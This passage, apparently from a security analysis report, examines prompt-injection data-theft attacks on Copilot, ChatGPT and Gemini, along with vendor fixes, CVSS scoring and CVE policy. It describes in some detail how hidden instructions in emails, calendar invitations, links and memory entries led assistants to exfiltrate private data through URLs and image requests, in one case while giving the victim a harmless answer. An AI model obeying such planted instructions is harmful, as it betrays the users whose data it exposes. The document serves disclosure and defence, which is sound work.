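Aim gave conflicting answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says that companies can configure Copilot to ignore email from outside, which would presumably have kept the hostile message away from the model. Both statements could be true if Microsoft added the setting while fixing the flaw. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such options.

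### "LLM scope violation"

Aim coined the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened inside Copilot. Ravia defines it as an attacker's instructions in untrusted text making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In his view, an email from outside the company should not be able to refer to information from inside it.

He acknowledges that EchoLeak already fits the category of indirect prompt injection, but argues that a narrower name helps engineers design a narrower defence. He compares this with the buffer overflow, an old type of flaw in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. Once engineers had singled out overflows in the stack, a particular area of memory, they could build a specific safeguard against them.

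Aim's term does identify a step between the injection and the leak, when a stranger's text causes the model to pick out someone's private data. Most accounts of these attacks concentrate on the injection and the leak themselves. A vendor could try to stop the attack at the middle step by not putting outside email and internal documents in the same request.

But the definition is hard to turn into a rule that a triage team could apply. Employees routinely want Copilot to combine outside and inside material, for example to draft a reply to a customer's email using the company's price list. In that case an outsider's message also causes the model to look at internal data, and the user's consent is only implied. Whether the definition applies depends on whether the model is serving the user or the outsider, which the model can't reliably tell. Goldman's paraphrase, that the model exposes data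 "beyond what it's authorized" to handle, adds to the confusion because Copilot was authorized to read the documents it leaked.

Microsoft did not use Aim's term in its CVE entry, which described the flaw as "Ai command injection" and placed it in a general category for injection flaws that long predates language models. Aim had a commercial interest in the term because it was offering a product that it said protected customers against scope violations.

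### What the case study adds

Reddy and Gujral worked only from public information, about two months after Aim's announcement, and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper can't independently confirm Aim's findings. Its main contribution is to set out the attacker's assumptions more carefully than Aim did. For example, they state that the victim must at least occasionally use Copilot and that the company's ordinary spam filters must let the email through.

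They also compare eight defences with the steps of the attack. They judge that four would stop the zero-click leak: restricting web addresses, a strict Content Security Policy, a controlled service for fetching images, and asking a person to approve the use of outside content. Labelling outside text so that the model can tell it apart would hinder the injection but not stop the leak. This fits Willison and Rehberger's view that limits are easiest to enforce where data leaves the system.

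The comparison, however, is based on reasoning rather than measurement. One passage refers to results "in our tests", but the paper's limitations section says the work included no experiments. The paper is also inconsistent about one defence. The text says EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but the table marks a similar restriction as failing to stop the zero-click leak. The text is more convincing, because a model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives.

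The claim that people considered prompt injection largely theoretical before EchoLeak is too strong, because Rehberger and others had been demonstrating leaks since 2023. EchoLeak was more serious than most of those leaks because the victim did not have to open or paste anything malicious.

### ShadowLeak

OpenAI received a similar report one week after the announcement of EchoLeak. Radware's *ShadowLeak* concerns Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that spends five to thirty minutes reading web pages and other sources before writing a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. Radware sent a user an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and open a URL containing them. The user then asked Deep Research for a report on that day's emails.

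Radware's first attempts failed because the agent refused to send personal details, or treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. After several rounds, Radware had a version that it says worked every time, though it does not say how many times it tried. Its example also made the attack easier, because the user asked the agent to read every source about a new employee, the subject of both the real email and the hostile one. A request to summarise the day's emails would have been a stricter test, and The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that such a request would also have set off the attack.

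Radware reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025. Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI the next day, and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack. According to Radware, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware. On 3 September OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved.

In The Record's slightly different account, OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw. Radware's timeline is probably more reliable, since Radware was waiting for news from OpenAI. Radware's press release is more favorable to OpenAI than the timeline, praising the company's collaboration without mentioning its silence in August.

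OpenAI confirmed to The Record that it had received the report through its bug bounty program. It said it welcomed research of this kind and was continually improving its protections against prompt injection, but it did not describe the fix or say whether anyone had used the flaw. Neither Radware nor The Record mentions a payment or a CVE.

### Theft from the vendor's own computers

In the 2023 image attacks, the user's browser sent the data out. In ShadowLeak, the agent sent it from OpenAI's servers by opening a web address, which changes who can prevent or detect the theft.

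A picture leak has to pass through the user's device, so the browser can enforce a Content Security Policy and a company can monitor or block the traffic on its own network. When Deep Research opens a page, the traffic bypasses both the browser and the company's network, and the user sees only the finished report. Radware also found no equivalent of the chat window's url_safe restriction on the addresses Deep Research could open, so an attacker did not need to find an approved site to send the data through.

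The two kinds of theft are less distinct than Radware suggests. Radware classifies EchoLeak as a leak through the user's browser, but the browser only contacted Teams, and Microsoft's service forwarded the request. A company monitoring its network would probably have seen only an ordinary connection to Teams.

When data is stolen from the vendor's servers, it is also hard for anyone but the vendor to tell whether criminals have used a flaw. Radware told The Record that it had not seen real attacks using ShadowLeak, but this is weak evidence because Radware also says the theft leaves no trace that a customer could find. OpenAI would have the relevant logs but has made no public statement about them. Microsoft, by contrast, said publicly that EchoLeak had not affected its customers.

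A vendor can fix a flaw on its own servers for everyone at once, whereas OpenAI had to add url_safe to each app separately.

### ZombieAgent

According to Radware, after ShadowLeak OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it was given, so it could no longer add a user's data to the end of one. On 26 September 2025, just over three weeks after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported a way round this rule. The hostile email supplied a set of ready-made addresses, and ChatGPT opened them in an order that spelled out the data. Rehberger had used the same idea against url_safe in December 2023, with images instead of web pages.

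Radware published the full sequence of its dealings with Bugcrowd and OpenAI:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September | Radware reports the attack; Bugcrowd asks for details within two hours |
| 27 September | Radware supplies the details |
| 29 September | Radware sends an improved version that it says works every time |
| 30 September | Bugcrowd reproduces the attack and forwards the report to OpenAI |
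| 28 October | Bugcrowd contacts OpenAI again after Radware asks about the case |
| 16 December | OpenAI fixes the flaw |

The fix came 81 days after the first report. Bugcrowd had reproduced the attack by the fifth day, so most of the delay came after the report reached OpenAI. Radware's findings, published on 8 January 2026, include no explanation from OpenAI, and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* includes no comment from the company.

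Radware used the name ZombieAgent for several attacks, only some of which are zero-click. In the basic one, ChatGPT leaks data when the user asks it to do something in Gmail. In another, a hostile email makes ChatGPT send addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker's server, which automatically emails the same message to them. Each recipient would have to use ChatGPT on their own inbox to spread the attack further, so it would spread more slowly than an ordinary computer worm.

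The version that gives ZombieAgent its name plants instructions in ChatGPT's memory that make it go back to the attacker's email before answering each new message. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by stopping ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail. To plant the instructions, Radware needed the user to share a hostile file with ChatGPT, which counts as a click under Radware's own definition.

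Radware's announcement does not clearly distinguish two attacks. Radware (2026) describes a "zero-click" vulnerability that allows a silent takeover, and says that a single malicious email could start a campaign inside an organisation. The email could steal data without a click, but the lasting takeover that Radware demonstrated began with a file. A vendor that rates attacks by what the victim has to do would rate the two differently.

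Radware also altered the medical history in a user's stored memories, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. That attack leaked no data, so checking web addresses would not have stopped it. In its timeline, Radware says OpenAI fixed "the vulnerability" on 16 December, but not whether the fix covered the memory attacks as well as the leak.

OpenAI's check on web addresses now also covers the pages that Deep Research opens. Radware had found no restriction on these in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, ChatGPT may show the user the information it is about to send and ask for confirmation.

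When the confirmation appears, the attack is no longer zero-click, because the victim has to approve it. This is an improvement because the user can see the data before it is sent. Some people will still approve a request that looks like part of their work, and Radware's email presented the attacker's server as an official system for checking employees' details.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

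Google's cases involve the calendar more than email. Anyone who knows a person's email address can usually send them an invitation, and its description can contain text that Gemini reads when the person asks about their schedule.

Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair had used this route in *Invitation Is All You Need*, their 2025 study of Gemini, which included the 14 attack scenarios. In some of them, Gemini carried out the attacker's instruction only after the user typed an ordinary reply such as "thanks". The researchers reported their findings to Google before publishing, and Google introduced protections in response. It is debatable whether such an attack is zero-click, because the user has to send Gemini two messages, but even a cautious person would have no reason to avoid sending either one.

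The security company Miggo found an attack on Gemini that needed only one question from the victim, The Hacker News reported in January 2026. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim asked Gemini about their meetings on a certain day, Gemini created a new calendar event and wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into it, while giving the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could then read the summary.

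In this attack, the data moved from one part of Google Calendar to another, where the attacker read it with ordinary access. Gemini didn't have to load an image or open a web address, so a rule about which addresses an assistant may open, such as OpenAI's, would not have stopped it. To prevent the attack, Google would have to restrict when Gemini may write to the calendar or require the user's approval first.

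The leak also depended on how the victim's company shared its calendars. Google could have blamed the customer's settings, but it fixed the flaw. Miggo's attack would fit two categories in Google's 2025 reward programme because it changed the victim's account and leaked private information. The Hacker News does not report a payment, a statement from Google, or the dates of the report and the fix. Without those dates, it is unclear whether the attack got past the protections that followed the study by Nassi and his colleagues or was already possible before them.

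GeminiJack, which the security company Noma published in December 2025, was closer to EchoLeak. It affected Gemini Enterprise, the version that searches a company's email, documents and calendars. An outsider could place instructions in a shared document, an invitation or an email. When an employee ran an ordinary search, Gemini could retrieve those instructions and send company data out in the web address of an image. Noma says Google worked with it on the fix and separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related search product. That is a bigger change than blocking a web address because it changes how the assistant handles the material it retrieves.

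### How the responses differed

None of the three vendors is known to have dismissed any of these reports as a content issue or as intended behaviour. This is a change from April 2023, when OpenAI declined to fix the picture leak, and it fits the rules the vendors have published since. The companies differed in how quickly they fixed the flaws and how much they disclosed.

| Attack | Product | Time from report to fix | What the vendor said publicly |
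|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Four to five months | Critical rating, CVE and a statement that no customers were affected |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | About seven weeks | Confirmed the report; no details of the fix |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | 81 days | No known statement |
| Miggo's invitation attack | Gemini and Google Calendar | Not published | No known statement |

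OpenAI was faster than Microsoft on both occasions, but the comparison is rough. Microsoft had to close gaps in Copilot's filters and in a Teams service, and that work probably involved several groups. OpenAI had to change how one agent opened web pages, and its first fix was so narrow that Radware bypassed it within weeks. Microsoft's April fix was also incomplete, but Microsoft found the remaining gaps before anyone published the attack.

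Microsoft's slower process left a better public record, which includes the company's own rating and description of EchoLeak. The dates for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent come almost entirely from Radware. If Radware had not written about them, ChatGPT users would probably never have learned of either flaw.

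## One-click attacks and how severity is scored

A one-click attack on an assistant works as soon as the victim opens a link, which may lead to the vendor's own website. In 2026 the data security company Varonis published three such attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft has fixed all three. Microsoft rated two of them Critical, although its bug bar rates theft that needs a click as Important. One of the two Critical attacks scored only 6.5 out of 10.

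### A link with a prompt inside

The links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons put a question in the assistant's message box, and in some cases Copilot's website submits it too. This is handy for bookmarks and shortcuts, but an attacker can put instructions in the link instead and send it to a stranger. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The victim, who is already signed in to Copilot, opens the link.
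2. Microsoft's website submits the attacker's text as if the victim had typed it.
3. Copilot looks up the data that the text asks for, using the victim's own access.
4. Copilot or the victim's browser requests a web address containing the data, and the attacker reads it in a server log.

Varonis calls the second step "parameter-to-prompt injection", after the part of a web address that holds the question. Varonis notes in *Reprompt* (2026) that Tenable had already described this weakness in ChatGPT and LayerX Security had described it in Perplexity.

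As with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, filters that check emails and documents don't help much, but the fault is easy to locate. The model should follow messages from its user, so the error is in the website, which treats a link as one of those messages. An engineer can fix it by making the website wait until the user presses Enter.

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
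|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Consumer Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Consumer Copilot |
| Reported | 31 August 2025 | Date not published | December 2025 |
| Fixed | 13 January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| CVE | None known | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-24301 |

The Reprompt dates come from Red Hot Cyber, a security news site. Reprompt appears never to have received a CVE. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* reported in January that it had none, and Varonis's own post doesn't mention one.

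Reprompt could reveal the victim's name, location, recently opened files and past conversations with Copilot. Copilot removed private data from the addresses it opened, but Varonis found that this safeguard checked only the first request. The attacker's server could also answer each request with a new instruction, so the original link did not show what the attacker would eventually take. Dolev Taler, who found the flaw, told Ars Technica that the attack kept running even if the victim closed the tab immediately (*A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot*, 2026). Varonis says there was "no limit" to the data an attacker could take this way, but the attack could reach only data available to Copilot in that person's session.

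Varonis also said that Reprompt did not affect business customers, but the company's next finding did. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an employee's email, calendar and company files. The attack used a link that made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into the address of a picture.

Microsoft had two protections against this. The first converted any picture code in Copilot's answers to harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser requested the picture while the answer was still arriving. The second was the site's Content Security Policy, but its approved list included Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address in the request. In EchoLeak a year earlier, a Teams service on the approved list had forwarded data in a similar way.

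An email subject line can be valuable, since many services put login codes there. Varonis says an attacker could also have reached salary records and acquisition plans. That follows from what Copilot can search, but Varonis's published walkthrough shows only the theft of a subject line.

According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers found the opening for the attack by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself. Copilot's explanations included an undocumented option that made a link do so. Without the option, the link only filled in the message box. In January 2026, TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users* reported that the Reprompt fix had made injection through links impossible. Microsoft already had the CoSnitch report by then, and the flaw stayed open for seven more months.

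CoSnitch could access more data than Reprompt because users can connect consumer Copilot to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. In tests, Varonis extracted the full text of an email containing a password. Varonis describes data leaving "enterprises", but Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability* (2026) lists only the consumer edition and personal Microsoft accounts as affected. A company would be exposed mainly if its employees had connected work accounts to their personal Copilot.

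Varonis also found that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could plant a false entry in Copilot's memory. This needed no special link, but it was not a one-click attack in the same sense because the user had to choose the attacker's page and ask about it. In one test, the planted entry made Copilot say that a known software flaw posed no risk. Microsoft had told Johann Rehberger on 6 December 2025 that it had fixed a similar problem with documents in consumer Copilot. Varonis dates its report only to that month, so it may have tested before the fix or found a way around it.

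Microsoft took 135 days to fix Reprompt and about eight months to fix CoSnitch, longer than it took to fix EchoLeak. The delay is hard to explain from the outside, since a website could apparently ignore the option in the link. Varonis says it has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch in a real attack, and it does not mention any payment in its posts.

### How the score works

Microsoft scores these flaws with version 3.1 of CVSS. The base score combines eight facts about an attack, which specialists write as a string of abbreviations called a vector. EchoLeak's vector begins with AV:N/AC:L, which stands for an attack over a network with low complexity, and its score is 9.3. Each setting except scope has a numerical weight:

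| Fact | EchoLeak's setting | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Over a network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability (A) | None | 0 |

Scope is "changed" when a flaw in one component harms something outside that component's control. The first four weights give a figure for how easy the attack is:

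Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The last three give a figure for the harm:

Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.657

Impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72

When the scope is changed, CVSS adds exploitability to impact, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up to one decimal place:

1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.30, or 9.3

Suppose EchoLeak had needed one click and were otherwise identical. The weight for user interaction would drop from 0.85 to 0.62, and exploitability would fall to 2.84:

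1.08 × (4.72 + 2.84) = 8.16, or 8.2

Requiring a click makes the attack 27% less exploitable by this measure, but lowers the score by only 1.1 points because the impact stays the same. That drop still changes the CVSS rating from Critical (9.0 and above) to High (7.0 to 8.9).

SearchLeak scored 6.5, so the click alone doesn't explain why it came out so far below EchoLeak. Changing EchoLeak's vector one setting at a time shows where the remaining points went:

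| Vector | Score |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak as Microsoft published it | 9.3 |
| The same, but the victim must click | 8.2 |
| The same, with a click and no loss of integrity | 7.4 |
| The same, with a click, no loss of integrity and unchanged scope | 6.5 |

The last row is SearchLeak's vector. More than half of the difference comes from Microsoft's decisions on integrity and scope, which it has not explained. Both attacks hid data in an image URL and sent it through another Microsoft service, so it is not obvious why Microsoft scored the scope as changed for only one of them.

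Microsoft's score for another flaw in the same product shows how much requiring a click lowers the severity score. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) gives a vector that matches SearchLeak's except that the victim does not have to do anything. That flaw scored 7.5, one point higher than SearchLeak.

### Whether SearchLeak scored 6.5 or 7.5

Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak, published on 4 June 2026, gives it a score of 6.5 and lists user interaction as required. Some trackers and news reports give 7.5 instead. The difference comes from a second vector, recorded in the change history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). Microsoft submitted its vector on 4 June, and an "initial analysis" on 8 June added one with no user interaction. Varonis did not publish its account of the attack until a week later, and Microsoft's one-sentence description of the flaw does not mention a link, so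 the only sign of a click at the time was the user interaction setting in Microsoft's vector.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* rejects a claim that the 7.5 came from the National Vulnerability Database, the American government's catalogue of CVEs, and says the database's entry shows the same 6.5 as Microsoft's. CVEFeed's copy of the history does not name the source of the second vector. Varonis's account supports Microsoft's scoring of user interaction, because the attack can't start until someone opens the link.

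STAR Labs' page on SearchLeak, *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), mixes the two versions. It lists a base score of 7.5 and a temporal score of 5.7, which adjusts the base score for whether exploit code and a fix are available. For SearchLeak, the adjustment multiplies the base score by about 0.86, so the 5.7 corresponds to a base score of 6.5. A base score of 7.5 would give a temporal score of 6.5.

TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gives a third score, 10 out of 10, which no published vector for SearchLeak produces. Varonis had written that Microsoft gave the flaw "a max severity rating of critical", and TechRadar may have mistaken Microsoft's highest severity rating for the highest CVSS score.

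### Why Microsoft calls a 6.5 Critical

Microsoft rates severity in words as well as numbers, and the two often disagree. Rehberger's Copirate 365 flaw is an even sharper case than SearchLeak, as STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows:

| Flaw | Victim's action, per Microsoft | CVSS score | CVSS label | Microsoft's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None | 9.3 | Critical | Critical |
| CoSnitch | Required | 8.8 | High | Critical |
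| SearchLeak | Required | 6.5 | Medium | Critical |
| Copirate 365 | Required | 5.3 | Medium | Critical |

Part of this disagreement comes from the CVSS formula. An attack that only steals data causes no loss of integrity or availability, so however much it steals, its score can't exceed 7.5 if the scope is unchanged or 8.6 if the scope changes. Both limits are below the range CVSS labels Critical. EchoLeak was rated Critical only because Microsoft also recorded a low loss of integrity. But in its own bug bar, Microsoft reserves the top rating for this kind of theft when the victim does nothing.

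CVSS scores also don't reflect how much the data is worth. CoSnitch scored higher than SearchLeak, although SearchLeak could search a company's files. Microsoft recorded a high loss of confidentiality for both, but added high losses of integrity and availability for CoSnitch. Without those two losses, CoSnitch would score 6.5, the same as SearchLeak. The false memories might justify the integrity rating, but Varonis did not demonstrate any loss of service. Microsoft credits two other finders for the CoSnitch CVE, one of them its own employee, and they may have reported something that Varonis did not.

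The formula can't explain why Microsoft used the word Critical for attacks that need a click. Three such flaws got that rating instead of the AI bug bar's Important. Microsoft has not given a reason. Some possible explanations fit the public documents better than others:

- Microsoft may have used a different scale. The CoSnitch advisory links the word "Critical" to Microsoft's general rating system for security updates, not to the AI bug bar. This has the most direct support, although the link doesn't show how the general system led to Critical.
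- Microsoft may have classed the flaws as something other than prompt injection. Its advisories describe SearchLeak and CoSnitch as command injection, a category much older than AI assistants. But it filed EchoLeak in a similar way, and EchoLeak's rating agrees with the AI bug bar.
- Microsoft may have used its discretion. This is always possible, but it doesn't explain why the exceptions all went the same way.
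- Microsoft may not count opening a link to its own site as a click. Its own vectors contradict this, because they record user interaction as required.

Microsoft's severity labels matter more to researchers than CVSS scores, because its consumer bounty pays twice as much for a Critical information disclosure as for an Important one, whatever the score. Readers can easily confuse the two scales. The CoSnitch advisory contains both "Critical" and "HIGH", and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* repeated only the lower label.

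### How much a click protects the victim

The best reason for treating one-click attacks as less serious is that people can decline to click. An attacker has to send the link, persuade someone to open it and hope the person is signed in to Copilot. CISA judged that attackers could not automate SearchLeak, according to the assessment reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824*. EchoLeak needed no persuasion, because its email could work even if the victim never opened it.

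The main counterargument is that the link looks safe. Companies teach employees to check where a link leads before they open it, and this one does lead to Microsoft. The Next Web points out that a filter judging links by domain reputation would also let it through. After clicking, the victim doesn't have to type a password or approve anything, so there is no second chance to notice the attack. Varonis advises users to read any prompt that a link fills in before it runs, but a CoSnitch link ran its prompt as soon as the page loaded.

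The protection from requiring a click also depends on whom the attacker is after. If each employee independently has a 5% chance of opening the link (an invented figure), an attacker who wants one particular person's email fails 95% of the time. An attacker who would accept anyone's email can send the link to 50 employees, and the chance that at least one opens it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Requiring a click therefore protects a company much less than it protects a single chosen victim, and SearchLeak affected the version that companies buy.

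CVSS 3.1 can't express this difference, because it has only two settings for user interaction. Opening a link to a trusted site counts the same as ignoring several warnings and installing a program. Version 4.0, published in 2023, divides user interaction into passive and active, but Microsoft still scored these flaws under 3.1.

A one-click attack can be more likely than a zero-click attack to succeed against a particular person. An employee who rarely asks Copilot anything would probably have escaped EchoLeak, but SearchLeak only needed them to click a link, which submitted the query for them.

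The lower rating for a click would be easier to defend if the click let the victim see what they were agreeing to.

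## Server-side fixes and the decision to assign a CVE

Microsoft fixed Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch on its own servers, so Copilot's users had nothing to install. SearchLeak and CoSnitch still received CVEs, but Reprompt appears to have none. Before 2024, the CVE Program allowed a CVE for a flaw in an online service only if someone other than the vendor had to act. It has since dropped that condition, but Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have each drawn different conclusions from this.

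### The 2019 rule

An administrator can use a traditional CVE entry to find out which version of a program is faulty and which update to install. An online service has no update for administrators to install, because the company that runs it can fix a flaw for everyone at once.

The CVE Program wrote this difference into its rules in 2019. Under *CNA Rules v3.0*, a CNA could assign a CVE to a flaw in an online service if the CNA owned the service, customers did not control it, and customers or peers had to act to resolve the flaw. The reasoning was that a CVE exists to help two or more parties communicate about a flaw, which is unnecessary when only the vendor has to act.

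Another clause allowed only the owner of an online service to assign CVEs for it. Someone who found an image-based data leak in Bing Chat or Bard in 2023 could therefore get a CVE only from the vendor, which had no grounds to assign one once it had fixed the leak itself. The lack of a CVE in those cases doesn't show how serious the vendor thought the flaw was.

In 2022 the Microsoft Security Response Center said it assigned CVEs to cloud flaws only when it wanted customers or the industry to take a specific action. Otherwise it contacted the affected customers directly and kept the notices as narrow as possible, partly to prevent the details from spreading too early.

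Direct notices work well when Microsoft knows whose data was taken. They are less useful when a researcher reports a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, because Microsoft has no affected customer to contact. The public then hears about the flaw only if the researcher writes about it.

### What changed in 2024

The CVE Program replaced these rules in May 2024, after about two years of drafting, and gave CNAs until 8 August to comply. It has revised the new rules twice. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

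The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) prohibit a CNA from deciding whether to assign a CVE based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence. A CNA should publish a flaw and assign a CVE if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor has to act or assess their own risk. A serious flaw therefore qualifies even when customers have nothing to do.

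The clause on significant harm uses "should", which the rules define as a recommendation, and the CNA decides what counts as significant. A vendor that judges a leak to be minor can therefore publish nothing and still comply with the rules.

When a product runs only on the vendor's servers, its CVE entry must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Microsoft put this tag on its EchoLeak entry in MITRE's CVE list. The entry gives the affected version as a dash because Copilot has no version number that customers could look up.

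Some CNAs may still be working from the old rule. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, one person complained that CVE-2025-34411 and CVE-2025-34412 had become ineligible for the CVE list, although the vendor had acknowledged both flaws. Someone signing as Art replied that the current rules permit CVEs for cloud-only software, and that it would have been better to leave the two entries published with the tag.

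### Who decides that a flaw is a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A false memory in a user's account arguably qualifies, because it is an unauthorised change to stored data. A distorted summary is harder to classify as a vulnerability, since conditions without a security impact should not count.

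The vendor gets to decide first. If it says that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. If it refuses a CVE, what happens next depends on whether the flaw is already public and why the vendor refused:

| Situation | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the vendor declines, has announced in advance that it won't assign a CVE, or does not answer within 72 hours | A Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign a CVE within 72 hours |
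| The flaw is not public, and the vendor says there is no vulnerability | The person asking must use the programme's dispute procedure |
| The flaw is not public, and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't assign a CVE | The person asking may request one from a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that no other CNA takes, or may assign one directly if they are a CNA with suitable scope |

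The last row is new. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), the person asking had to open a dispute in that case too.

OpenAI and Google can therefore no longer keep a public flaw off the list just by declining to assign a CVE. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) record a remark that the programme has no mechanism for blocking a CVE. If a vendor declines to write one, someone else will, and the vendor can then dispute it. But a researcher has to know about this route and take the trouble to use it. Radware could have asked for a CVE after it published ShadowLeak, but its account of the attack does not mention one.

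Version 4.2.0 also revised a clause important for prompt injection. Under the new wording, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor made a specific mistake in building it. The 2025 version covered only detection, and its example of an exception was a product that failed to detect a pattern it explicitly claimed to detect.

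EchoLeak got past both kinds of protection. Its email evaded a prompt injection filter, which alone would probably not count, since no such filter catches everything. But Copilot's link remover overlooked one form of Markdown, and its list of approved sites included a service that forwarded requests anywhere. Those were specific mistakes, as was url_safe's approval of every address on bing.com. Under the clause, a CVE is therefore more likely for a flaw in the channel that carries the data out than for the injection itself.

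The CVE Program has not defined "fundamentally ineffective". The term could be read to cover filters against prompt injection, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through. Every successful evasion would then be a vulnerability, which would leave little of the rule, since it exists because some defences fail some of the time.

The CVE Program also recommends separate CVEs for flaws that a vendor can fix independently. Microsoft reported fixing Rehberger's memory flaws in December 2025 and fixed the leak through web pages in the chat in March 2026, so it could evidently fix the memory flaws and the leak independently. Only the leak is known to have a CVE.

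### Microsoft's policy

In June 2024, a month after the rules changed, Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't have to do anything. The Microsoft Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* explained that customers and partners could learn from flaws Microsoft had already fixed, and that the new rules encouraged issuing these CVEs. Microsoft acknowledged that some customers won't want to spend time on these entries, so it added a column to its public list of flaws showing whether customers need to act.

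Microsoft applied this promise to CoSnitch. In *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, the Microsoft Security Response Center says that Microsoft has already fully mitigated the flaw, that users don't need to do anything, and that it published the CVE for transparency.

Microsoft's promise to publish CVEs covers only critical flaws, so if it rated a one-click attack Important, outsiders would probably never see the rating. Reprompt could be such a case, though Microsoft has not published a severity for it. The limit explains why one-click attacks rated Important would be hard to find, but not why Microsoft rated three others, Copirate 365, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, Critical.

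### Google's policy

Google made a similar promise in late 2024, but only for Google Cloud, its division that sells computing services to businesses. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, the division said it would assign CVEs to critical flaws in its products even when users had nothing to install, and would use the same tag as Microsoft.

Google appears to do this and sometimes more. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include a critical flaw from July 2026, CVE-2026-14934, in three of its data and coding services. A missing permission check could have let one customer take over another's repository. Google had already fixed the flaw and told customers they did not need to act. Google also assigned CVE-2026-2473 to a flaw in Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications, although it rated that flaw only High and did not ask customers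 to act.

Whether this policy covers Gemini depends on the product. Gemini Enterprise, the target of the GeminiJack attack, belongs to Google Cloud and has at least one CVE. The consumer Gemini app is not a Google Cloud product, so the policy does not obviously apply to it. Gemini in Google Calendar, which Miggo attacked, is harder to classify because Google sells Calendar to companies as part of Workspace and also offers it free to individuals. No CVE is known for any of the Gemini attacks that Rehberger, Miggo, Noma or Nassi and his colleagues described.

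### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's CVE policy, published on 20 November 2025, covers flaws found outside the company's normal internal security work, which in practice are mostly those reported by outsiders. OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, such as an app on a user's computer, but not to flaws on its servers. The flaw must also be exploitable and important. OpenAI does not assign CVEs for misconfigurations, merely informative findings, or "defense-in-depth" fixes, which add a further layer of protection.

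The policy also excludes model safety issues, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around OpenAI's usage policies. It does not mention prompt injection by a third party. An attack that steals a user's email fits the policy's general description because it compromises the confidentiality of data, but a triager who called it a safety issue would rule it out of scope. OpenAI labeled Rehberger's first memory report a safety issue in 2024.

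Even a correctly labelled injection usually wouldn't get a CVE, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent both fall under this exclusion. SpAIware might not, since OpenAI fixed the leak by releasing a new version of its macOS app. OpenAI's policy can therefore treat equally harmful leaks differently depending on where the faulty code was.

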